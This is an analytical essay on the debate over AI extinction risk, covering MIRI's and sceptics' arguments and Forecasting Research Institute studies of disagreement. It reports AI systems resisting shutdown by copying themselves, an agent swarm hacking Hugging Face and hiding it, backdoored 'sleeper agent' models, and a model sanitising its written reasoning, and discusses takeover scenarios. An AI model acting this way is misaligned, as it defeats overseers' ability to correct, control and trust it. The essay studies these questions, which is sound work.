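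Disputes about what should count as evidence don't fit the five categories well. Andreessen told Fridman that arguments for extinction make no testable predictions, while Eliezer Yudkowsky described a specific moment of danger, when a system can deceive its operators or get past their security. The models classified this disagreement as factual, but it is at least partly about standards of evidence. The AI company Mechanize makes a complaint similar to Andreessen's in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

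### The two main texts

The fullest case that AI poses an extinction risk is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that if superhuman AI is built, people will by default lose control of it. *The Problem*, from their Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same case more briefly. The main sceptical text is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people should treat AI as a tool and not as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They don't mean to belittle AI, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

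The argument for AI extinction risk depends on five claims: AI will far exceed human ability, it will have goals its makers didn't intend, people won't be able to correct its mistakes in time, it will be able to kill everyone, and society will fail to stop it. Sceptics dispute all five. Someone who deliberately used AI to make a plague could cause a catastrophe even if the second claim were false, because the AI would be doing what its user wanted. Eight of the podcast's guests thought this misuse was the real danger.

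### Will superintelligence arrive soon, or suddenly?

Superintelligence could arrive in 2029 after steady progress that everyone could follow, or in 2060 after a jump that took a few weeks. The later arrival would probably be more dangerous, because people would have little time with systems just below the dangerous level.

MIRI expects AI to reach human level soon and pass it quickly. Its researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and they see no reason for progress to pause at the human level. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, but a company can often make an AI bigger just by connecting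 more chips. Once AI can do AI research, it could also speed up its own improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products that use them, and from the much slower spread of those products through the economy. A hospital, for example, can't safely let a new system make its diagnoses the week it comes out, no matter how well the system does on exams. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

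This is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will vanish by 2030. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the risk of extinction, because an AI company can put a new system to work on its own research the day it finishes training it. A sceptic needs a reason to think that research would be slow too. One podcast guest's reason was that science already improves its own tools, yet still needs exponentially more resources to keep progressing at a steady rate. Two others pointed out that the computing infrastructure takes years to build.

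Whether progress speeds up once AIs do the research depends on how much more work each improvement takes than the last. Suppose AIs do all the research and work twice as fast each time their ability doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), the third takes about 7, and the whole endless series fits into four years, though in practice physical limits would stop it somewhere. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though the AIs keep getting better. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI research.

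*How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 explainer in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are close to AI that improves itself without human input. Both companies are describing their own prospects. If they're right, that is strong evidence that such AI will arrive early, but it doesn't by itself show that the improvement will be sudden.

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that gradual early effects don't prove that AI is continuous with earlier inventions. She thinks their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Those failures would be evidence against a low ceiling on AI's abilities, but little evidence of how fast hospitals and factories will change.

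The essay also describes what its authors think is the median outcome, without trying to attach probabilities. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance can agree with them about the median, since the other 80% of futures may look quite normal. But their view conflicts with MIRI's, because MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in.

Even a modest delay between human-level AI and superintelligence could matter a lot, so people who disagree about its length could reach very different estimates of the risk. One commenter on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong thinks that three years of working with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, though this is only a guess.

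### Will AI systems acquire goals their makers did not intend?

MIRI starts from the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but reliably changes its plans to get around whatever the opponent does. MIRI argues that any AI that can finish a long and difficult project in the real world must similarly keep steering toward a result when things go wrong. In this sense the AI has a goal, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does.

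Developers can't write the goal they want directly into an AI system. They reward behaviour they like, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside the system so that it behaves that way more often. But many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. A system whose goal is people's welfare and one whose goal is approval might give identical answers until the second finds a way to get approval that its developers would hate.

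Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and in doing so gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once led them to eat well. Soares told the *Clearer Thinking* podcast that a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one once they could make Oreos and Doritos. In a similar example from the book, summarised by AI Frontiers, people now eat sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost nothing else in common with sugar. An AI with enough power over its surroundings might likewise satisfy its goals with something very far from human flourishing.

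LeCun thinks the comparison fails because of evolution. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from our history as a social species, and that nobody has much reason to build it into a machine. He would give AI systems explicit objectives and guardrails, including one to obey humans. He expects AI to become more controllable as it improves, just as turbojets became safer.

MIRI answers that an AI doesn't need a drive to dominate. The chess engine Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win. An AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, has more resources, and prevents people from giving it a different goal. This is a convincing reply to the point about evolved drives but a weaker one to the proposal of an obedience objective, since an AI that really had that objective would let people switch it off. The question is whether anyone can reliably train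 an AI to have it.

LeCun says that language models can't be controlled in the way he proposes. His guardrails belong to a different design, so they offer no protection if systems built on language models reach superhuman ability first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who is worried about extinction, has instead proposed AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. MIRI doubts that such AI could become very capable, because it regards solving long problems and pursuing a goal as essentially the same thing.

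A more difficult objection for Yudkowsky and Soares comes from Paul Christiano, who is also concerned about the risk. He suggests that selective breeding might be a better comparison than evolution, because breeders watch each generation and keep the friendliest animals, whereas evolution wasn't directed at making humans care about anything in particular. Dogs aren't perfect, but they turned out much better than the sucralose example would suggest. Christiano thinks a careful process of this kind could keep working until AIs are well beyond human ability. MIRI could reply that breeders see how a dog behaves in the situations it will face, while nobody can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over. That reply depends heavily on the next premise, that a mistake at that point would be final.

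In laboratory tests, models have learned to seek power and have tried to avoid being shut down, for instance by copying themselves to another server. In 2026, a swarm of agents inside OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what it had done. This evidence from current systems counts against the view that AI will simply do what its makers want. It doesn't show that the systems had lasting goals of their own, because an agent may also break rules to finish an assigned task.

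The best-known earlier experiment, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" (2024), is weaker evidence here than MIRI's description might suggest, because the researchers deliberately gave the model its hidden goal. They trained it with secret instructions, which it then hid from its evaluators. The experiment is still a good demonstration that tests can miss a hidden goal.

### Can people correct mistakes in time?

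Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. MIRI thinks this method will stop working when failure is most dangerous. An AI too weak to take over has no reason to reveal that it would if it could, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of what it will do later. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching. The first real test comes when the AI is strong enough to succeed, and by then it may be too late to change its goals.

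LeCun expects a series of smaller tests instead. He thinks people will build systems about as smart as a cat, learn how to control them, and add guardrails as they build smarter ones. He also expects many organisations to have AIs of similar ability, so if a few go rogue, the rest can help stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that capability isn't the same as power, because even a brilliant system can do little damage if its owners limit its access, audit its actions and build in ways to shut it down.

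MIRI replies that people build AI so that it will have a large effect on the world, so they give it access. An AI buried underground with no network connection would be safe but useless. This fairly describes the commercial pressure, but access comes in degrees. A company could let an AI write software without letting it install that software on the power grid.

Yampolskiy sets the standard much higher than he needs to. He compares keeping superintelligence safe to writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. But survival only requires that no bug both kills everyone and goes unnoticed until too late. Banks and airlines manage something like this with software that is full of errors.

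His argument from time is stronger, but it depends on the risk staying roughly constant. A 1% chance of unrecoverable failure every year adds up to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the risk starts at 1% but people learn from each year's near misses and halve it annually, the total stays below 2%. So two people can agree that next year's risk is 1% and reach very different conclusions about the century, because one expects people to learn faster than the systems become dangerous.

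Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are weak evidence on this question. Humanity recovered from them, as LeCun would expect, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect recovery while AI systems are too weak to win. Better evidence would be whether the tools for catching mistakes improve along with the models. Developers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its new Astra model was better at sanitising that record. This makes correction harder, although developers have other ways to monitor a system.

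LeCun's hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones also looks somewhat less reliable after an incident in which a swarm of agents took part. The AIs guarding a system may share the faults of the one that misbehaves if they come from the same training process. Using guards from several developers would test his idea better.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. The nation would win a war against us for the same reason a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. It could prepare several attacks at once and would need only one to succeed. It might also wipe people out without attacking them, by building so many self-replicating machines that their waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

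MIRI admits that ten thousand times the thinking wouldn't produce ten thousand times the technology. A car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because there is still traffic and time in the store. Experiments would slow the scientists down, so MIRI expects them to rely on careful planning and on very small machines or microbes that they could test quickly. It is hard to say how much this would help, because cells would still take time to grow even after two hundred years of thought.

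The concerned side usually can't say how AI would cause human extinction. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, calls such arguments "sci-fi".

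MIRI again responds with a chess analogy. You can't predict which moves Stockfish will play against you, but you can predict that you'll lose. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks vagueness alone refutes the argument. But we know Stockfish will win because it has beaten people in many games under fixed rules. It also starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI would start with no army or factories of its own.

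Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined some of the routes to extinction in a 2025 report. According to Gulf News, they concluded that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, though this could change if militaries gave AI a role in decisions about using them. They took engineered diseases more seriously and thought AI could transform the design of new pathogens, but they imagined people, not an autonomous AI, carrying out the attack.

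LeCun said in 2024 that language models gave no more help with biological weapons than a search engine and a library, and that building such a weapon takes practical skills that no text can teach. His first claim now looks wrong if RAND is right about pathogen design. The need for practical skills is still a serious obstacle, at least until an AI can control laboratory equipment or persuade people to do the work.

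Another podcast guest objected that even a very capable AI would need power stations, chip factories and people to repair its computers. If it brought down civilisation before it could replace all this, it would stop working too, and some humans would probably survive. One reply is that the AI could wait until robots could run everything. That is reasonable, but it requires a long and visible period of construction, which gives people more time to notice.

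Some sceptics suggest that a superintelligence would keep people around in order to trade with them, citing the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Under this law, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI points out that horses lost their work after the car was invented. The law implies that both sides gain at some wage, but not that the wage is enough to live on. If an AI can do a person's daily work in one second, it will never pay more for that work than one second of its computing time is worth, and it may gain much more by taking the land that grows the person's food.

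On the whole, recent evidence supports the premise that AI could kill everyone less than it supports the other claims about AI's abilities and behaviour. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help making the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, which shows that some people seek such help. Its head, Dario Amodei, warned the same month that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over much of the internet and do billions of dollars in damage. Both are alarming, but killing everyone is far harder, and neither example bears directly on whether it is possible. A permanent loss of control would not require an AI to be able to kill everyone.

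### Will society respond adequately?

MIRI's figure of more than 90% assumes that governments do not respond aggressively in the near future. Suppose someone accepts that figure and thinks an adequate response would remove the risk entirely. If they give such a response a 10% chance, their overall probability of extinction is at least 81%. If they give it a 70% chance, their overall probability could be as low as 27%, even though they agree with MIRI on every technical question. The likelihood of an adequate response was also the superforecasters' main point of disagreement with Carlsmith.

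MIRI gives several reasons to expect a poor response. A cautious company that stops can't make its competitors stop. Shutting AI down will become more expensive as more of the economy depends on it. And companies have not always kept their promises. OpenAI, for example, set up a team to work on controlling superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later, after several resignations. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but governments did not treat it as one.

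The record up to September 2026 fits this fairly well. Members of both parties in the US Congress had proposed rules such as mandatory "kill switches", but none of the bills had made much progress, according to the Hindustan Times. The White House had asked developers to submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, but did not require it. On the other hand, several executives of AI companies had endorsed slowing down. There had also been no large disaster yet, and governments often do much more after one. Whether that would be soon enough depends on the earlier question of whether people get a second chance.

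Narayanan is more hopeful about how prepared society is for catastrophic risks. He writes in his slides, "We have work to do but we're on track." In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning policies that help society adapt to developments nobody predicted. Stronger computer security and better detection of new diseases would help against an AI, a terrorist or an accident.

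They also think that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. MIRI, by contrast, wants nobody to build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Each policy is sensible if its supporters are right about the first three premises. Better disease detection would do little against a system that can invent attacks faster than people can understand them. If no such system is coming, a long halt would give up many benefits.

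But people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the premises. Oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right to oppose a slowdown, but because AI is *not* a normal technology, since adversaries would keep improving their attacks while defenders made no progress.

The weakest part of the resilience plan is that governments have to carry it out. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends resilience against calls for stricter measures but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Sceptics who expect society to cope are therefore relying on investment that mostly hasn't happened yet. MIRI's proposal for an international halt has the same problem to a greater degree, because it would need far more cooperation from governments.

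## Cruxes, and what happened when the two sides looked for them together

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion, or at least shift it substantially. People often argue hard about premises that have little effect on their conclusions. Someone might spend an hour insisting that robots are too clumsy to be dangerous, lose the argument, and leave with the same estimate of extinction risk.

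### How to find a crux

A supporting reason makes a conclusion somewhat more plausible to someone who would hold it anyway. A topic of dispute is anything two people disagree about, whether or not it affects their conclusions. Neither is necessarily a crux, and a claim can be a crux for one person and a side issue for another. The simplest way to check whether a claim is a crux for someone is to ask them, "If you found out tomorrow that you were wrong about this, what would your estimate be?"

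A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, taught a procedure for finding one. Two people state the conclusion they disagree on, and each looks for claims that would change their own mind, instead of attacking the other's case. When they find a crux they share, they reword it into a claim they could check. Then they investigate it or, if they can't, repeat the procedure on that claim.

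Take Ana and Tom again, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 50%. Ana says, "Robots can barely fold laundry, so an AI couldn't do much in the physical world." Tom asks what she would think if robots became as dexterous as people next year. "I'd go up a little," she says, "but someone would still notice the AI misbehaving and switch it off." So robots were only a supporting reason for her low estimate. Tom then asks what her estimate would be if the AI could keep itself running while its owners tried to stop it. "Then I'd say 20%." Tom realises that this matters to him too. "I've been assuming it could. If people could reliably shut it down, I'd drop to 10%."

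"Reliably shut it down" is too vague to check, so Ana and Tom settle on a more specific question: by 2030, will an independent laboratory find that an AI can keep a copy of itself running for a week while a team tries to delete it? Ana gives this a 2% chance and Tom gives it 80%.

The remaining numbers follow from their current estimates, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of what they would think after each result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Tom would be at 60% after a yes, since 80% × 60% + 20% × 10% = 50%. Ana would be at about 0.6% after a no. Either result would narrow their disagreement, from 49 percentage points now to 40 after a yes or about 9 after a no.

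### The tournament that failed to bring them together

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, who included superforecasters and specialists in the various risks, forecast threats to humanity, discussed their forecasts, and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, explained the purpose in episode #200 of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that people who debate policy on these risks usually assume the risks are large enough to matter, but rarely state their starting belief. He wanted to put the experts' and forecasters' numbers side by side, and accepted that both might be wrong.

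The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster. Their estimates of extinction risk were further apart, differing eightfold, and months of discussion did little to close either gap. Their forecasts for the near future were often much closer. For example, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2035 (AI systems reached that standard in 2025).

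Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of whether people could be persuaded. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI extinction risk before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another saw people post less as the tournament went on. FRI designed a follow-up partly to test these criticisms.

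### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The follow-up, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics had all put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two domain experts. For the concerned side, the researchers looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

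The researchers chose people whose views on AI risk were far apart, so the group medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general. Nearly all the sceptics were generalist forecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is about AI and how much reflects the difference in profession. Many of the concerned participants came through one funder's contacts, so they may also have shared arguments and blind spots.

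The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could transform the world soon. They had three chances to question experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

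All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
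| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved closer together, but mostly for reasons other than the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun responding to AI risk after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another concerned participant was no less worried than before, but their forecast fell because they had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which the study counted separately.

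Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. (A sixth sceptic's forecast rose only because the original answer contained a typo.) The sceptics' median rose, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Overall, they did not generally move towards the concerned side.

This result is less unusual than it may seem. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% called it complicated. The survey also describes some scholars who kept their theories but learned under what conditions each one held. Those scholars could usually run an experiment, while Rosenberg's participants had to argue about the year 2100.

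### Did they simply misunderstand each other?

The study tested four explanations of the disagreement. The first, suggested by the critics, was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for both positions, and the researchers compared each side's own arguments with the other side's summary of them.

The lists mostly matched. The sceptics emphasised that extinction needs many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for extinction risk are theoretical. The concerned participants correctly attributed all three points to them. The sceptics knew that the other side worried about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and companies with incentives to be careless.

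The summaries did miss some points that mattered to the people who held them. In the researchers' main lists, the sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon and that there is little reason to expect AIs to want to harm people, but the concerned group's summary doesn't list either point separately. The concerned group's list opens with the claim that survival needs many things to go right, which the sceptics' summary leaves out.

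Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" when they present it and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because they never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned side. Only the sceptics were given the reading list. The study is therefore a fairly good test of whether well-informed forecasters become more concerned after hearing the case for concern, and a weaker test of whether worried specialists would become less concerned after the same exposure to the sceptical case.

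### Measuring how much a question matters

The next explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should agree much more once they knew how those things had turned out. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone made ten-minute forecasts on the 33 most promising and spent about an hour on each of four.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it did. The researchers used the averaging rule from Ana and Tom's example to calculate how likely each participant should consider catastrophe if the crux didn't happen. They then needed a way to rank the cruxes.

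Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Call the person's current forecast *u*, their forecast after a yes *u₁*, and their forecast after a no *u₀*. If *c* is the chance of a yes, then:

value of information = *c* × D(*u₁*, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*u₀*, *u*)

where D(*x*, *u*) = *x* log(*x*/*u*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *u*))

D is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it increases the more the forecast changes. It uses logarithms so that a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% still registers next to changes of several percentage points. A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe happens would get the highest possible score, so the researchers also give each score as a share of that maximum.

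Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical participant's best question with two examples, in both of which the crux has a 20% chance of happening. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% would lower that to 6.2% if the crux happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would raise that to 3.37% if the crux happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The concerned person's question is worth about 5% of the maximum, and the sceptic's almost 10%. The sceptic's figure is higher, despite a much smaller change in percentage points, because the sceptic had much less uncertainty to begin with.

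Many plausible questions scored zero. For example, in FRI's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code behind the study, a participant called Eve (all the names are aliases) thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. She put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and such an attack would not have changed her estimate.

"Crux" also has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the measure depends on how likely an event is as well as how much it would change someone's mind. The researchers use "red flag" for an event that would greatly raise a person's estimate, even if they think it almost certainly won't happen. Two incidents in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people would have raised the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave this about a one-in-400 chance by 2030, so they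 expected to learn little from watching for it.

Value of discrimination measures whether the answer to a question would bring two particular people closer to agreement. The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

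The researchers work through the question for Blake, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that the answer will be yes, and would barely change the risk estimate either way. Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance of a yes, and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% after a yes or lower it to 19.4% after a no. Their estimates would then be about 30 percentage points apart after a yes and 19 after a no, compared with 22.7 now.

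To weight these outcomes, the measure combines the pair's two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460, so the combined odds are √(0.176 × 0.460) = 0.285, which is a probability of 22%. The expected gap is then 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. They would end up only one point closer. (Rosenberg and colleagues print 21.48 points, which is what you get by taking their logarithmic result, a 5.35% reduction in disagreement, off the original gap.)

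The averaging rule explains why even a sensible crux can narrow a disagreement so little. With Yael's own 31.5% as the probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her current forecast already allows for both results. The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely, which lowers their combined probability to 22%. Ana and Tom's 2% and 80% also combine to 22%, but by the same calculation their expected gap falls from 49 points to 16. A strong double crux therefore needs two people who disagree sharply about whether something will happen and who would change their minds a lot when they found out. Blake and Yael disagreed only mildly about their question, and the answer would not have changed their minds much.

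### What 2030 could settle

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out the way one person's answers would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities METR looks for | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
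| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
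| US growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Economic growth is a topic of dispute but almost nobody's crux. More than half of each group saw little connection between 4% growth and catastrophe, although people often treat growth as a sign of how powerful AI is becoming. A rule requiring companies to test AI systems before release also had no value of information for the median member of either group.

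Both groups gave alignment a 5% chance of being solved, but solving it would greatly reassure the concerned group and would not change the typical sceptic's view. The sceptics' views depended more on whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone and whether AIs would be caught seeking power. Research that resolved one side's main uncertainty would often do little to resolve the other's.

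The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 30%, would lower that to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their own estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who puts it at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her estimate in either case. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grows from 30 points to about 33.

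The study found that the near-term questions explained little of the disagreement. On the METR question, nearly all the sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes. Some of the concerned participants would also worry more, because dangerous systems had arrived early, while others would be somewhat reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. The small expected convergence therefore came mostly from the case where the answer was no, which would make the concerned side a little less worried.

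The sceptics' low starting estimates also limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, because 10% × 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Seven years of news may also be too little evidence to settle a question about the next 77 years.

But the 5% figure may understate how much events could narrow the disagreement. The researchers asked about each event alone, and several alarming ones at once might change minds more. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist shutdown, a concerned person may imagine it holding out against a government, while a sceptic imagines a case that only technically counts. The two could give different answers and still react the same way to a real incident.

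It is also unclear whether people can predict their own reactions. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AIs killing growing numbers of people, the median participant said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median answer was 17%, which was lower than before, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't affect their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the policy response. These answers are a useful record of what people say would change their minds, but weak evidence of what actually would.

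The METR question remains open until the end of 2030, but a yes now looks much more plausible than the sceptics' median of 1%, given the attack on Hugging Face and the laboratory tests in which models copied themselves to avoid shutdown. An incident doesn't meet the criteria by itself, because an evaluator has to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. Breaking into a server doesn't show that a model could survive a determined effort to switch it off.

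It's also unclear what the third ability requires. An AI that rents space from several cloud companies and restarts a copy whenever someone deletes one might qualify. Hiding inside a secured computing cluster would be far harder, especially for a large model that needs specialised chips. Two evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, which is a serious weakness in the study's best crux.

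Even a clear yes would leave most of the disagreement in place. The median sceptic said it would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median concerned participant would still be at 25%.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. They also had similar expectations of powerful AI, so the sceptics' position didn't depend on AI staying weak. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

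The wider set of harms included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median probabilities for at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

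The concerned group worries mostly about this century, while the sceptics spread their worry over the next ten centuries. The two sides also differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said never.

Sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI surpasses people at most cognitive work. Some important tasks might keep needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. AI would need advanced robotics to gain much power over the physical world, and it might run short of useful training data. People could also decide not to use it widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% from the concerned side.

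The similar totals of 40% and 30% are good evidence that the sceptics don't regard advanced AI as harmless, but weaker evidence that the two groups agree about extinction, because the totals include much less severe outcomes. The groups disagreed most about whether AI would soon kill everyone without people intending it. For an AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, a factor of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.03% and 0.5%, a factor of 17. The sceptics were more pessimistic than the other group about misuse of AI causing a large drop in well-being this century, at 4% against 2%.

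Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the sceptics' 20% for the years 2200 to 3023 may reflect little more than a sense that a lot could go wrong in eight centuries.

The two sides could agree on whether explosive economic growth will happen, or even see it happen, and still disagree about the risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance to the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Every concerned participant gave it a higher chance than any sceptic did. Yet across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI this useful would have to be controllable, and others that it would have to be dangerously capable.

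A few sceptics objected to the label, because they were worried too. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. For sceptics like these, the dispute over extinction probabilities may not be a crux for policy.

### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation was that the groups differ about much more than AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would be gone by 2100, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves. Neither group found a reason to change its starting point in eight weeks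 of conversation.

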